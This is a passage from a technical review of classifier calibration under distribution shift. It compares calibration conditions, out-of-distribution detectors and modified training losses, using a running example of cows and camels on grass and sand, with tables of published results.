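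If the calibration set has no cows on sand, the formula leaves out the half of the test data that shows them, so the estimated loss can be low even when the classifier gets all of those pictures wrong. An estimated density ratio may still give the other pictures ordinary-looking weights, so the gap may go unnoticed.

Noisy inputs cause a different problem. In the Gaussian example from Mahajan and colleagues, every point has a positive training density, even at the centre of the missing cell, so the overlap condition holds. But adding the missing cell at test time changes the correct probabilities. At its centre, the probability of $z_1=+1$ is 0.53 under the training distribution and 0.12 when all four cells are equally common. This is not a covariate shift, so weighting training examples by their inputs alone doesn't give the correct test loss.

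### Matching accuracy at each confidence level

Calibration can carry over to new data even if the inputs look very different. *Expectation Consistency Loss* derives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient under covariate shift. For calibration of the predicted class, it requires at each confidence level $c$ that

$$E_{X\sim p(X\mid\hat P=c)}\left[P(\hat Y=Y\mid X)\right]=E_{X\sim q(X\mid\hat P=c)}\left[P(\hat Y=Y\mid X)\right]$$

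The two sides are the classifier's accuracies at confidence $c$ on training-distribution data and on test data. If they are equal at every confidence level, the classifier is as well calibrated on the test data as on training-distribution data. The proof averages the chance of a correct prediction over all inputs that receive the same confidence.

The paper illustrates this with a single input variable centred on −0.5 in training and 0.5 at test time. The classifier gives one class a probability of 0.75 at both $x=-1$ and $x=1$, where the true probability is 0.5. The shift changes how often each point occurs, but a prediction of 0.75 is too high by 0.25 in both distributions.

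This condition needs a weaker form of overlap than importance weighting does. Every confidence level that occurs on test data must also occur among ordinary examples, because otherwise the left side is undefined, but the ordinary examples don't have to include the new combination. The paper does not list this requirement as an assumption, but it follows from the definition. It is also reflected in the paper's bound on the estimation error, which grows without limit as the number of ordinary examples in a confidence bin goes to zero.

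A camel on grass can satisfy this overlap requirement and still break the condition. The classifier is right about ordinary cows on grass with a confidence of about 0.9997, and these cows provide the overlap. If the label names the animal, the classifier is wrong about camels on grass at the same confidence. The condition must hold for calibration to carry over, but checking it requires knowing how often the classifier is right on the new inputs.

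The paper turns the condition into a training loss that penalizes differences between the two sides. The method uses labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and estimates the probability of each class with an extra output layer. One experiment trained LeNet-5 on two sets of digits and tested it on a third. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. TransCal uses importance weighting. The last column uses labels from the test domain.

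| Test digits | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Expectation consistency | With test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

These are large improvements, but the shift is in the style of the digits, such as from clean handwriting to photographed house numbers. When a combination is missing from the training data, the extra output layer could make the same mistake as the classifier. It learns from the same labels and uses the same features, so it may also treat a camel on grass as a cow. The two sides would then appear to match. Nobody appears to have tested this.

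### Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect unusual inputs and either lower the confidence only on those or send them to a person. Some out-of-distribution scores use the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, its highest logit or its energy. Others measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested how well such scores find a classifier's mistakes, using the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. On unseen subtypes from Entity-13, a vision transformer had an area of 0.105 with ordinary confidence, 0.120 with the highest logit and 0.159 with a feature distance. On pictures from unrelated classes, the specialized scores often did better than ordinary confidence. For a transformer trained on house numbers and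 tested with CIFAR-10 pictures mixed in, the area was 0.049 with the feature distance and 0.053 with confidence. None of the tested methods beat ordinary confidence across the whole range of shifts.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that when logits are very large, rounding can worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, about 82% of a vision transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1. The AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax can preserve differences that rounding would erase, but it can't create differences that aren't in the logits.

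Familiar parts are a problem for any score that judges each part separately. Suppose a score adds one number for the animal and another for the ground, with higher totals for more familiar inputs. Then

$$s(\text{cow, grass})+s(\text{camel, sand})=s(\text{cow, sand})+s(\text{camel, grass})$$

because both sides add the same four numbers. If both ordinary combinations score above a threshold, at least one of the new combinations must too. To flag both, a score has to consider which animal appears with which ground.

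A feature distance can do this if the network has kept both cues. In the two-cue example, the camel on grass is at $(3,-1)$, a distance of 2 from the nearest training point. That distance is large only if the training pictures of each class are tightly clustered. If gradient starvation has removed the animal from the features, the distance will be close to zero.

### Checking the parts and their arrangement

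Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called CoOD, which scores parts and their arrangement separately. It uses a pretrained CLIP model and needs no further training:

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as the handle and body of a cup.
2. CoOD locates each part in the picture, blurs everything else and checks how well the part matches its description. The average match, multiplied by the probability of the class, gives the component score.
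3. It matches points on these parts to points in a small set of training pictures, and finds the shift, rotation or stretch that best lines them up. The arrangement score is high when matching points look alike and line up well.
4. It adds the component score to a weighted arrangement score and flags pictures with a low total.

Liu and colleagues tested CoOD on two sets of unusual arrangements. The first regroups real ImageNet classes that have similar parts in different arrangements. The second contains generated images of objects with a part in an impossible position. In the table, "missed" is the share of unusual pictures that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

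| Score | AUROC, regrouped classes | Missed | AUROC, impossible objects | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over class descriptions | 0.688 | 78.0% | 0.545 | 95.5% |
| Energy | 0.655 | 82.1% | 0.591 | 93.8% |
| CoOD, fast version without arrangement score | 0.646 | 83.4% | 0.811 | 58.0% |
| Full CoOD | 0.754 | 66.7% | 0.942 | 46.4% |

The softmax score is barely better than chance on the impossible objects, which fits the idea that familiar parts make a new arrangement look ordinary. Full CoOD is much better but still misses almost half of these objects and two thirds of the regrouped classes. It also processes only 1.5 pictures per second, compared with 89 for the softmax score.

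It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from checking the arrangement, because the last two rows also differ in their features. The fast version uses features of the whole picture instead of separate features for each part. It reaches 0.811 on the generated pictures without an arrangement score, so part of the signal may come from how the generator draws the objects. The improvement is smaller on the regrouped classes, which use real photographs.

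CoOD probably wouldn't flag a cow on sand. It zooms in on the object and suppresses the background, so it would mostly compare the cow's head, legs and body with those of other cows. This is useful if the classifier also ignores the background, because the cow is then easy to recognize. If the classifier relies on the background, CoOD would check a different part of the picture from the one that caused the mistake.

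These experiments also measure detection, not calibration. A detector could correctly flag every new combination without measuring how often the classifier is right on those combinations. To turn the detector's score into a calibrated confidence, a developer would need labelled examples or a justified assumption about the classifier's accuracy on them.

### What carries over to new combinations

The Gaussian example confirms that Ovadia and colleagues' warning about ordinary calibration also applies to missing combinations. It is less clear whether calibration also gets steadily worse as combinations move further from the training data, because Camposampiero and colleagues varied that distance but measured only accuracy.

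Calibration results on corrupted images may be too optimistic for compositional shift, because Su and colleagues found that confidence fell less on unseen subtypes than under equally damaging corruption. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for combinations of features withheld from training.

The remedies that Roschewitz and colleagues recommend are also untested under compositional shift, where they might give different results. Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. In the two-cue example, gradient descent leads to the same direction from any starting weights, so every member would eventually classify the camel on grass as a cow. Deep networks may differ more from one another, but members trained on the same pictures could still all rely more on the ground than on the animal.

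Pretraining could help more, because a large collection of photographs probably includes cows on beaches. A fair test of new combinations would require removing those pictures from the pretraining data as well.

Recalibration with unrelated pictures tends to lower confidence in general, so it would probably reduce overconfidence on new combinations. It would also lower confidence on combinations that the network classifies correctly. The benchmarks of Mahajan and colleagues would be a good place to measure both effects, because they already have labelled test pictures for every withheld combination.

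## Tests of changed training objectives

Researchers have also tried to prevent miscalibration by changing the training loss. A new loss can have three effects on shifted data, which papers often report together as better reliability. It can raise accuracy, so that the classifier labels more cows on sand correctly. It can lower confidence on all pictures alike. Or it can lower confidence more on ambiguous pictures, where the evidence is weak, than on clear ones.

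Lowering confidence everywhere can reduce expected calibration error (ECE) without making confidence more informative. Suppose a classifier gives half of its shifted test images a confidence of 0.99 and classifies 80% of them correctly. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.95 and classifies 70% of them correctly. Its ECE is 0.22. A new loss that lowers the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.70 brings the ECE to 0. But the order of the confidences is unchanged, so the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stays at 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

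### How each loss changes the gradient

The cross-entropy gradient, $p_k-t_k$, always pushes the correct class's logit up. Label smoothing, which Roschewitz and colleagues included in their comparison, gives every class a small share of the target. With smoothing $\lambda$ and $K$ classes, the gradient reaches zero at the finite margin

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda/K}{\lambda/K}$$

and pushes the margin back down beyond it. With $\lambda=0.1$, this margin is 2.9 for two classes and 6.8 for 100. It is the same for every class, so a network flexible enough to fit all its smoothed targets would have equal training margins across classes.

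In the two-cue example, smoothing with $\lambda=0.1$ reduces the logit for the cow on grass from 10 to 2.9. The weights still point in the direction $(3,1)$, so the camel on grass gets a logit of 2.4. The classifier calls the camel a cow with confidence 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the cow on grass. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 3.4 would have the same effect.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, which reduces the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently. Its gradient is

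$$(p_k-t_k)\left[(1-p_y)^\gamma-\gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y\right]$$

With $\gamma=2$, the factor in brackets is 0.60 when $p_y=0.5$, 0.029 when $p_y=0.9$ and 0.0003 when $p_y=0.99$. The factor stays positive, so margins on separable data still grow without limit. In a linear model they eventually grow like $\tfrac13\log t$ instead of $\log t$.

Both losses also lower confidence on ambiguous inputs that the training data cover well. If 70% of the examples at some input belong to one class, cross-entropy is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.70 for that class, label smoothing with $\lambda=0.1$ at 0.68, and focal loss with $\gamma=2$ at about 0.58. This makes a classifier underconfident on unshifted data, but the lower confidence may partly offset its overconfidence after a shift.

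Margin penalties act directly on the margin $m$, as either a cap or a floor. A cap, such as $\alpha\max(0,m-c)$, adds a constant downward push of $\alpha$ when the margin is above $c$. With two classes, the upward push from cross-entropy at a margin of 5 is only 0.0067, so a cap with $c=5$ and $\alpha=0.01$ is enough to hold the margin there. A floor, such as $\alpha\max(0,c-m)^2$, adds an upward push below $c$ and has no effect above it, so large margins keep growing.

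### Two margin regularizers

The loss that Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proposes includes a floor on the true-class margin $m$:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+0.1\,\max(0,1-m)^2+0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a slightly noisy and blurred copy of the picture $x$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the last term penalizes predictions that change between the picture and its copy. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. ECE is in percentage points in the table and the rest of this section.

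| Training loss | Accuracy | Mean true-class margin | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.4% | 2.31 | 24.6 | 3.4 | 20.0% |
| Focal loss | 62.9% | 1.89 | 12.9 | 3.2 | 20.9% |
| Label smoothing | 65.4% | 2.15 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 22.3% |
| Margin and consistency | 69.2% | 3.64 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 24.6% |

Temperature scaling brings the ECE of all four networks within a point of one another, so most of the difference comes from the overall scale of the logits. The new loss did raise accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted pictures, but Khazem measured calibration only on ordinary ones.

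The average true-class margin rose although confidence fell, which can happen when a network makes fewer or milder mistakes. If nearly all of the ordinary network's ECE is overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 88%, compared with at most 72% for the new network. The margins need checking, however, because the paper gives the same two averages, 2.31 and 3.64, for a different architecture, ConvNeXt-Tiny.

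The consistency term may even work against the third effect, because it rewards a network for being as confident about a blurred picture as about the sharp one. That is reasonable while the blur is mild, but confidence should fall if blurring removes something the prediction depends on.

Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, began with the opposite problem. They adapted pretrained models that match pictures with text to medical images, training only a small set of prompt parameters, and found that some of the resulting classifiers were underconfident. Most of the margins were below 1. Their multi-class margin regularizer is

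$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance, over a training batch, of the gaps between the true class's logit and every rival's. They used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. Differentiating the two added terms shows that they push a gap up when it is below $\mu+\alpha/(2\beta)$, here 5 above the batch average, and down when it is above that value. The regularizer therefore draws the gaps together while raising their average.

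For one model on retinal images, the two terms improved calibration only when used together. Average ECE was 4.4 with cross-entropy, 5.5 with only the mean term, 6.4 with only the variance term and 3.4 with both.

The regularizer had the lowest ECE of all tested methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and medical image type on ordinary data, but in only 4 of the 12 on data from other sources. The table shows how much the results varied.

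| Model and images | ECE, ordinary data: cross-entropy → regularizer | ECE, shifted data: cross-entropy → regularizer | Accuracy, shifted data: cross-entropy → regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 4.4 → 3.4 | 33.7 → 20.1 | 32.9% → 33.4% |
| QuiltNet, retina | 3.5 → 2.4 | 15.4 → 23.7 | 40.1% → 27.9% |
| QuiltNet, tissue slides | 6.2 → 8.6 | 28.2 → 33.6 | 46.5% → 46.8% |

On the tissue slides, the model was already overconfident, so raising its margins made calibration worse. More generally, the ranking of existing calibration methods on ordinary data poorly predicted their ranking on shifted data. In 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and none of the correlations was significantly positive.

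Neither study reports margins separately for each class, so we don't know whether either regularizer makes them more equal across classes. Khazem's floor raises only the smallest training margins and leaves differences above 1 unchanged. The variance term of Sharifdeen and colleagues is more likely to bring the classes' margins closer together, but it compares each gap with the average for the whole batch, and a common class contributes most of that average. Neither regularizer simply shrinks all margins, as a higher temperature does.

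### Limiting which cues the network uses

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, changed the loss so that the background can't help to lower it. They use convolutional networks in which every logit is a sum of contributions from patches of the picture, as in BagNet. During training, a mask marks which patches show the object. For each rival class $k$, let $o_k$ be the part of the true class's margin over $k$ that comes from the object, and $c_{k,j}$ the part from background patch $j$. Ordinary cross-entropy is

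$$\log\sum_k\exp\Bigl(-o_k-\sum_j c_{k,j}\Bigr)$$

and context-regularized cross-entropy is

$$\log\sum_k\exp\Bigl(-o_k+\sum_j |c_{k,j}|\Bigr)$$

The new loss increases when the background contributes to the logit in either direction. In the two-cue example, the animal contributes 1 to the logit for a cow on grass and the ground contributes 9. The ordinary loss is 0.000045 and the new loss is 8.0. Training can reduce the new loss by removing the ground's contribution and increasing the animal's. The model then assigns high confidence to the right label for a camel on grass, and 0.5 for a picture of grass without an animal.

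They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on new pairings of object and background. In Waterbirds-100, the training pictures show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. This is the same two-cell arrangement as in the cows and camels example, and Compositional Risk Minimization has no guarantee for it. The masks supply the missing information about whether the label refers to the bird or the background. In Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds, the test pictures show breeds in settings where they did not appear during training. A third test replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures.

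| Test | Cross-entropy, ordinary | Cross-entropy, shifted | Context-regularized, ordinary | Context-regularized, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100 | 98.5% | 38.4% | 94.4% | 79.1% |
| Spawrious (hardest version) | – | 79.8% | – | 88.7% |
| ImageNet, new backgrounds | 82.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 76.8% |

The background's share of the patch contributions on Waterbirds-100 fell from 59% to 10%. Simply blanking out the background during training reached only 64.4% on the shifted birds. Causal Feature Alignment, which also uses masks, reached 77.5%, but its results varied enough between runs that the difference from 79.1% may be due to chance. Pretraining on ImageNet may also have helped all of these networks, since it could have included images of waterbirds on land.

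These results are about accuracy, although Setpal and Liu describe the ordinary network's mistakes as highly confident. With two classes, confidence is at least 0.5, so the ordinary network's average confidence on the shifted birds exceeded its accuracy by at least 0.116. The new network, at 79.1% accuracy, could be well calibrated, or its confidence could still be 0.2 too high. The new loss also does not limit the object's contribution, so margins can keep growing.

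The background may still influence the prediction through the object patches, because each patch in the last layer of a deep network also depends on the pixels around it. For example, a patch on the bird's back can carry information about the water behind it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, restrict a different cue, fine image detail. They filter some of the training pictures in much the same way as JPEG compression, which removes fine texture and keeps broad shapes. On ordinary pictures this makes the network underconfident, so they also compute the gradient $g_c$ of a calibration loss on unfiltered pictures. When it conflicts with the main gradient $g$, meaning that $g\cdot g_c<0$, they replace $g$ with

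$$g-\frac{g\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c$$

For example, if $g=(-2,3)$ and $g_c=(1,0)$, the update uses $(0,3)$. This removes the part of the step that would increase the calibration loss, at least for small steps. The main loss is dual focal loss, a variant of focal loss that also takes the strongest wrong class into account.

With DenseNet-121 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the full method had an ECE of 8.5, compared with 41.2 for cross-entropy. But dual focal loss alone lowered it to 10.0, so filtering and gradient correction account for only a small part of the improvement. Accuracy rose from 48.4% with cross-entropy to 50.2% with dual focal loss and 52.7% with the full method.

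On Office-Home, where the test pictures come from a visual style absent from training, ECE fell from 36.5 to 20.4 and accuracy stayed at about 34%. Temperature scaling the ordinary network did better, with an ECE of 15.1, and temperature scaling the new network reduced its ECE to 13.9.

None of these tests withholds a combination of attributes from training. The filter probably wouldn't help much with a cow on sand, because green grass and beige sand differ in broad areas of colour, which the filter preserves.

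### Keeping the uncertainty of early training

A network's calibration is often best partway through training, before its margins grow large. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, save a copy of the network at the epoch with the lowest ECE on validation data. They then train with two extra loss terms. The first penalizes differences from the saved network's predictions, $p^{\text{early}}$, and the second penalizes differences from a prediction $q$ that depends on how close the image's early features are to each class's average.

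Combining the gradients of all three terms shows that the loss on a training picture is lowest at

$$p^*=\frac{t+\alpha\,p^{\text{early}}+\beta\,q}{1+\alpha+\beta}$$

where $t$ is the usual target and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the extra terms. With $\alpha=\beta=0.2$, a picture to which both early predictions gave a true-class probability of 0.6 has a final target of 0.89. If they gave it 0.99, the target is 0.997. The method therefore resembles label smoothing with a different amount for each picture.

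For ResNet-50, ECE on ordinary test images fell from 3.4 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2 to 1.3 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy rose slightly on both. When Xie and colleagues saved a later, more accurate copy instead, ECE was higher, at 2.1 and 6.2. They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an older language model, on one set of science questions and tested it on others. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 25.4 to 12.5 and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.1%. On ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 18.3 to 9.3, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6%.

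They also checked the third effect. They divided CIFAR-10 pictures into those the saved early network was certain about and those it was uncertain about. With cross-entropy, confidence in the uncertain group eventually rose almost to the level of the certain group. With the new loss, it stayed lower. The loss itself partly produces this difference, because it rewards agreement with the same network that defined the groups. Confidence separated familiar pictures from those of another dataset only slightly better than before, with an average AUROC gain of 1.3 points across four tests.

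The method can retain uncertainty only about training images. In the two-cue example, cows on grass and camels on sand have equally large margins throughout training, so every example gets the same softened target. The method then reduces to ordinary label smoothing, and the model still confidently classifies the camel on grass as a cow.

### Giving difficult examples more weight

Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, study networks that average the predictions of several smaller classifiers, called experts, with weights that depend on the input. Such a network can be miscalibrated after a shift even if each expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives. For example, a network might weight the experts differently for two groups of inputs, yet give both groups a confidence of 0.8 and be right on 90% of the first and 70% of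 the second. If the groups are equally common, the errors cancel and accuracy at that confidence is 80%. If the second group becomes three times as common as the first, accuracy falls to 75%.

Their Robust MoE loss gives training examples with large losses more weight. Each example $i$ in a batch, with loss $L_i$, receives the weight

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta L_j}}$$

and the training loss is $\sum_i q_iL_i$. With $\eta=1$, an example with a loss of 3 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a loss near zero. A second version, Robust Filtered, adds the weighted loss to the ordinary one and applies it only to examples on which the experts disagree or the mixture does worse than its best expert.

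Giving mistakes extra weight lowers the model's confidence. For example, 90% of the examples at some input might belong to one class. With $\eta=1$ and the weights treated as constants in each update, training then settles at a probability of 0.75 for that class instead of 0.90.

Wong and colleagues tested both losses and the method of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled. They looked separately at the images on which people often disagreed.

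| Training method | Accuracy, all pictures | ECE, all pictures | Accuracy, low agreement | ECE, low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with ordinary cross-entropy | 92.0% | 5.5 | 63.7% | 28.1 |
| Frequency-aware gradient rectification | 91.9% | 5.1 | 64.3% | 26.2 |
| Robust MoE | 90.4% | 9.0 | 61.2% | 7.4 |
| Robust Filtered | 91.0% | 1.3 | 62.4% | 12.2 |

Robust MoE improved calibration on the ambiguous pictures but worsened it overall. Its predictions were probably underconfident overall, because temperature scaling reduced the overall calibration error from 9.0 to 3.6 but raised the error on ambiguous pictures from 7.4 to 11.5. Robust Filtered improved calibration both overall and on the ambiguous pictures, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

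More importantly, the new losses changed how confidence varied with human agreement. Ordinary training kept average confidence near 0.9 even on the most ambiguous pictures, where accuracy was about 60%, but with the new losses, confidence fell as agreement fell. This is the clearest example among these studies of confidence responding to weaker evidence, and ambiguity was measured by human agreement rather than by the network.

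Robust MoE also reduced ECE under some changes of domain. When models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, it reduced ECE from 18.3 to 3.3 with almost no change in accuracy. When paintings were held out for testing instead, ECE fell from 14.1 to 8.8, but accuracy also fell, from 76.7% to 69.2%.

A recombined picture need not be ambiguous to people, however. Almost everyone would label a clear photograph of a camel on grass correctly, so confidence that follows human disagreement would have no reason to fall. The theory does not cover this case either. Wong and colleagues prove that

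$$E_{\text{test}}[L]\le L_{\text{robust}}+\frac1\eta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{test}\,\|\,\text{train})$$

where $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the weighted loss over the whole training distribution. If some test pictures had no chance of appearing in training, the divergence is infinite and the bound places no limit on the test loss.

### Which effects the studies measured

The table lists what each study measured on shifted data for its main results. ECE appears under average confidence because it compares confidence with accuracy, but ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence fell.

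| Study | Accuracy | Average confidence or ECE | Confidence as evidence weakens | Compositional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khazem | Yes | Ordinary data only | No | No: corrupted pictures |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No: other medical datasets |
| Setpal and Liu | Yes | No | No | Yes: new pairings of object and background |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No: corruption, new sites and styles |
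| Xie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: ordinary pictures, grouped by early confidence | No: corruption and new question sets |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes: by human agreement | No: ambiguous pictures, new styles, comments about particular groups |

None of these main results includes the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on shifted data. Waterbirds-100 would allow that test, since its shifted pictures have clear labels. Comparing the ordinary and context-regularized networks on it before and after temperature scaling would show whether regularization ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably or only changes the scale of the confidence scores.
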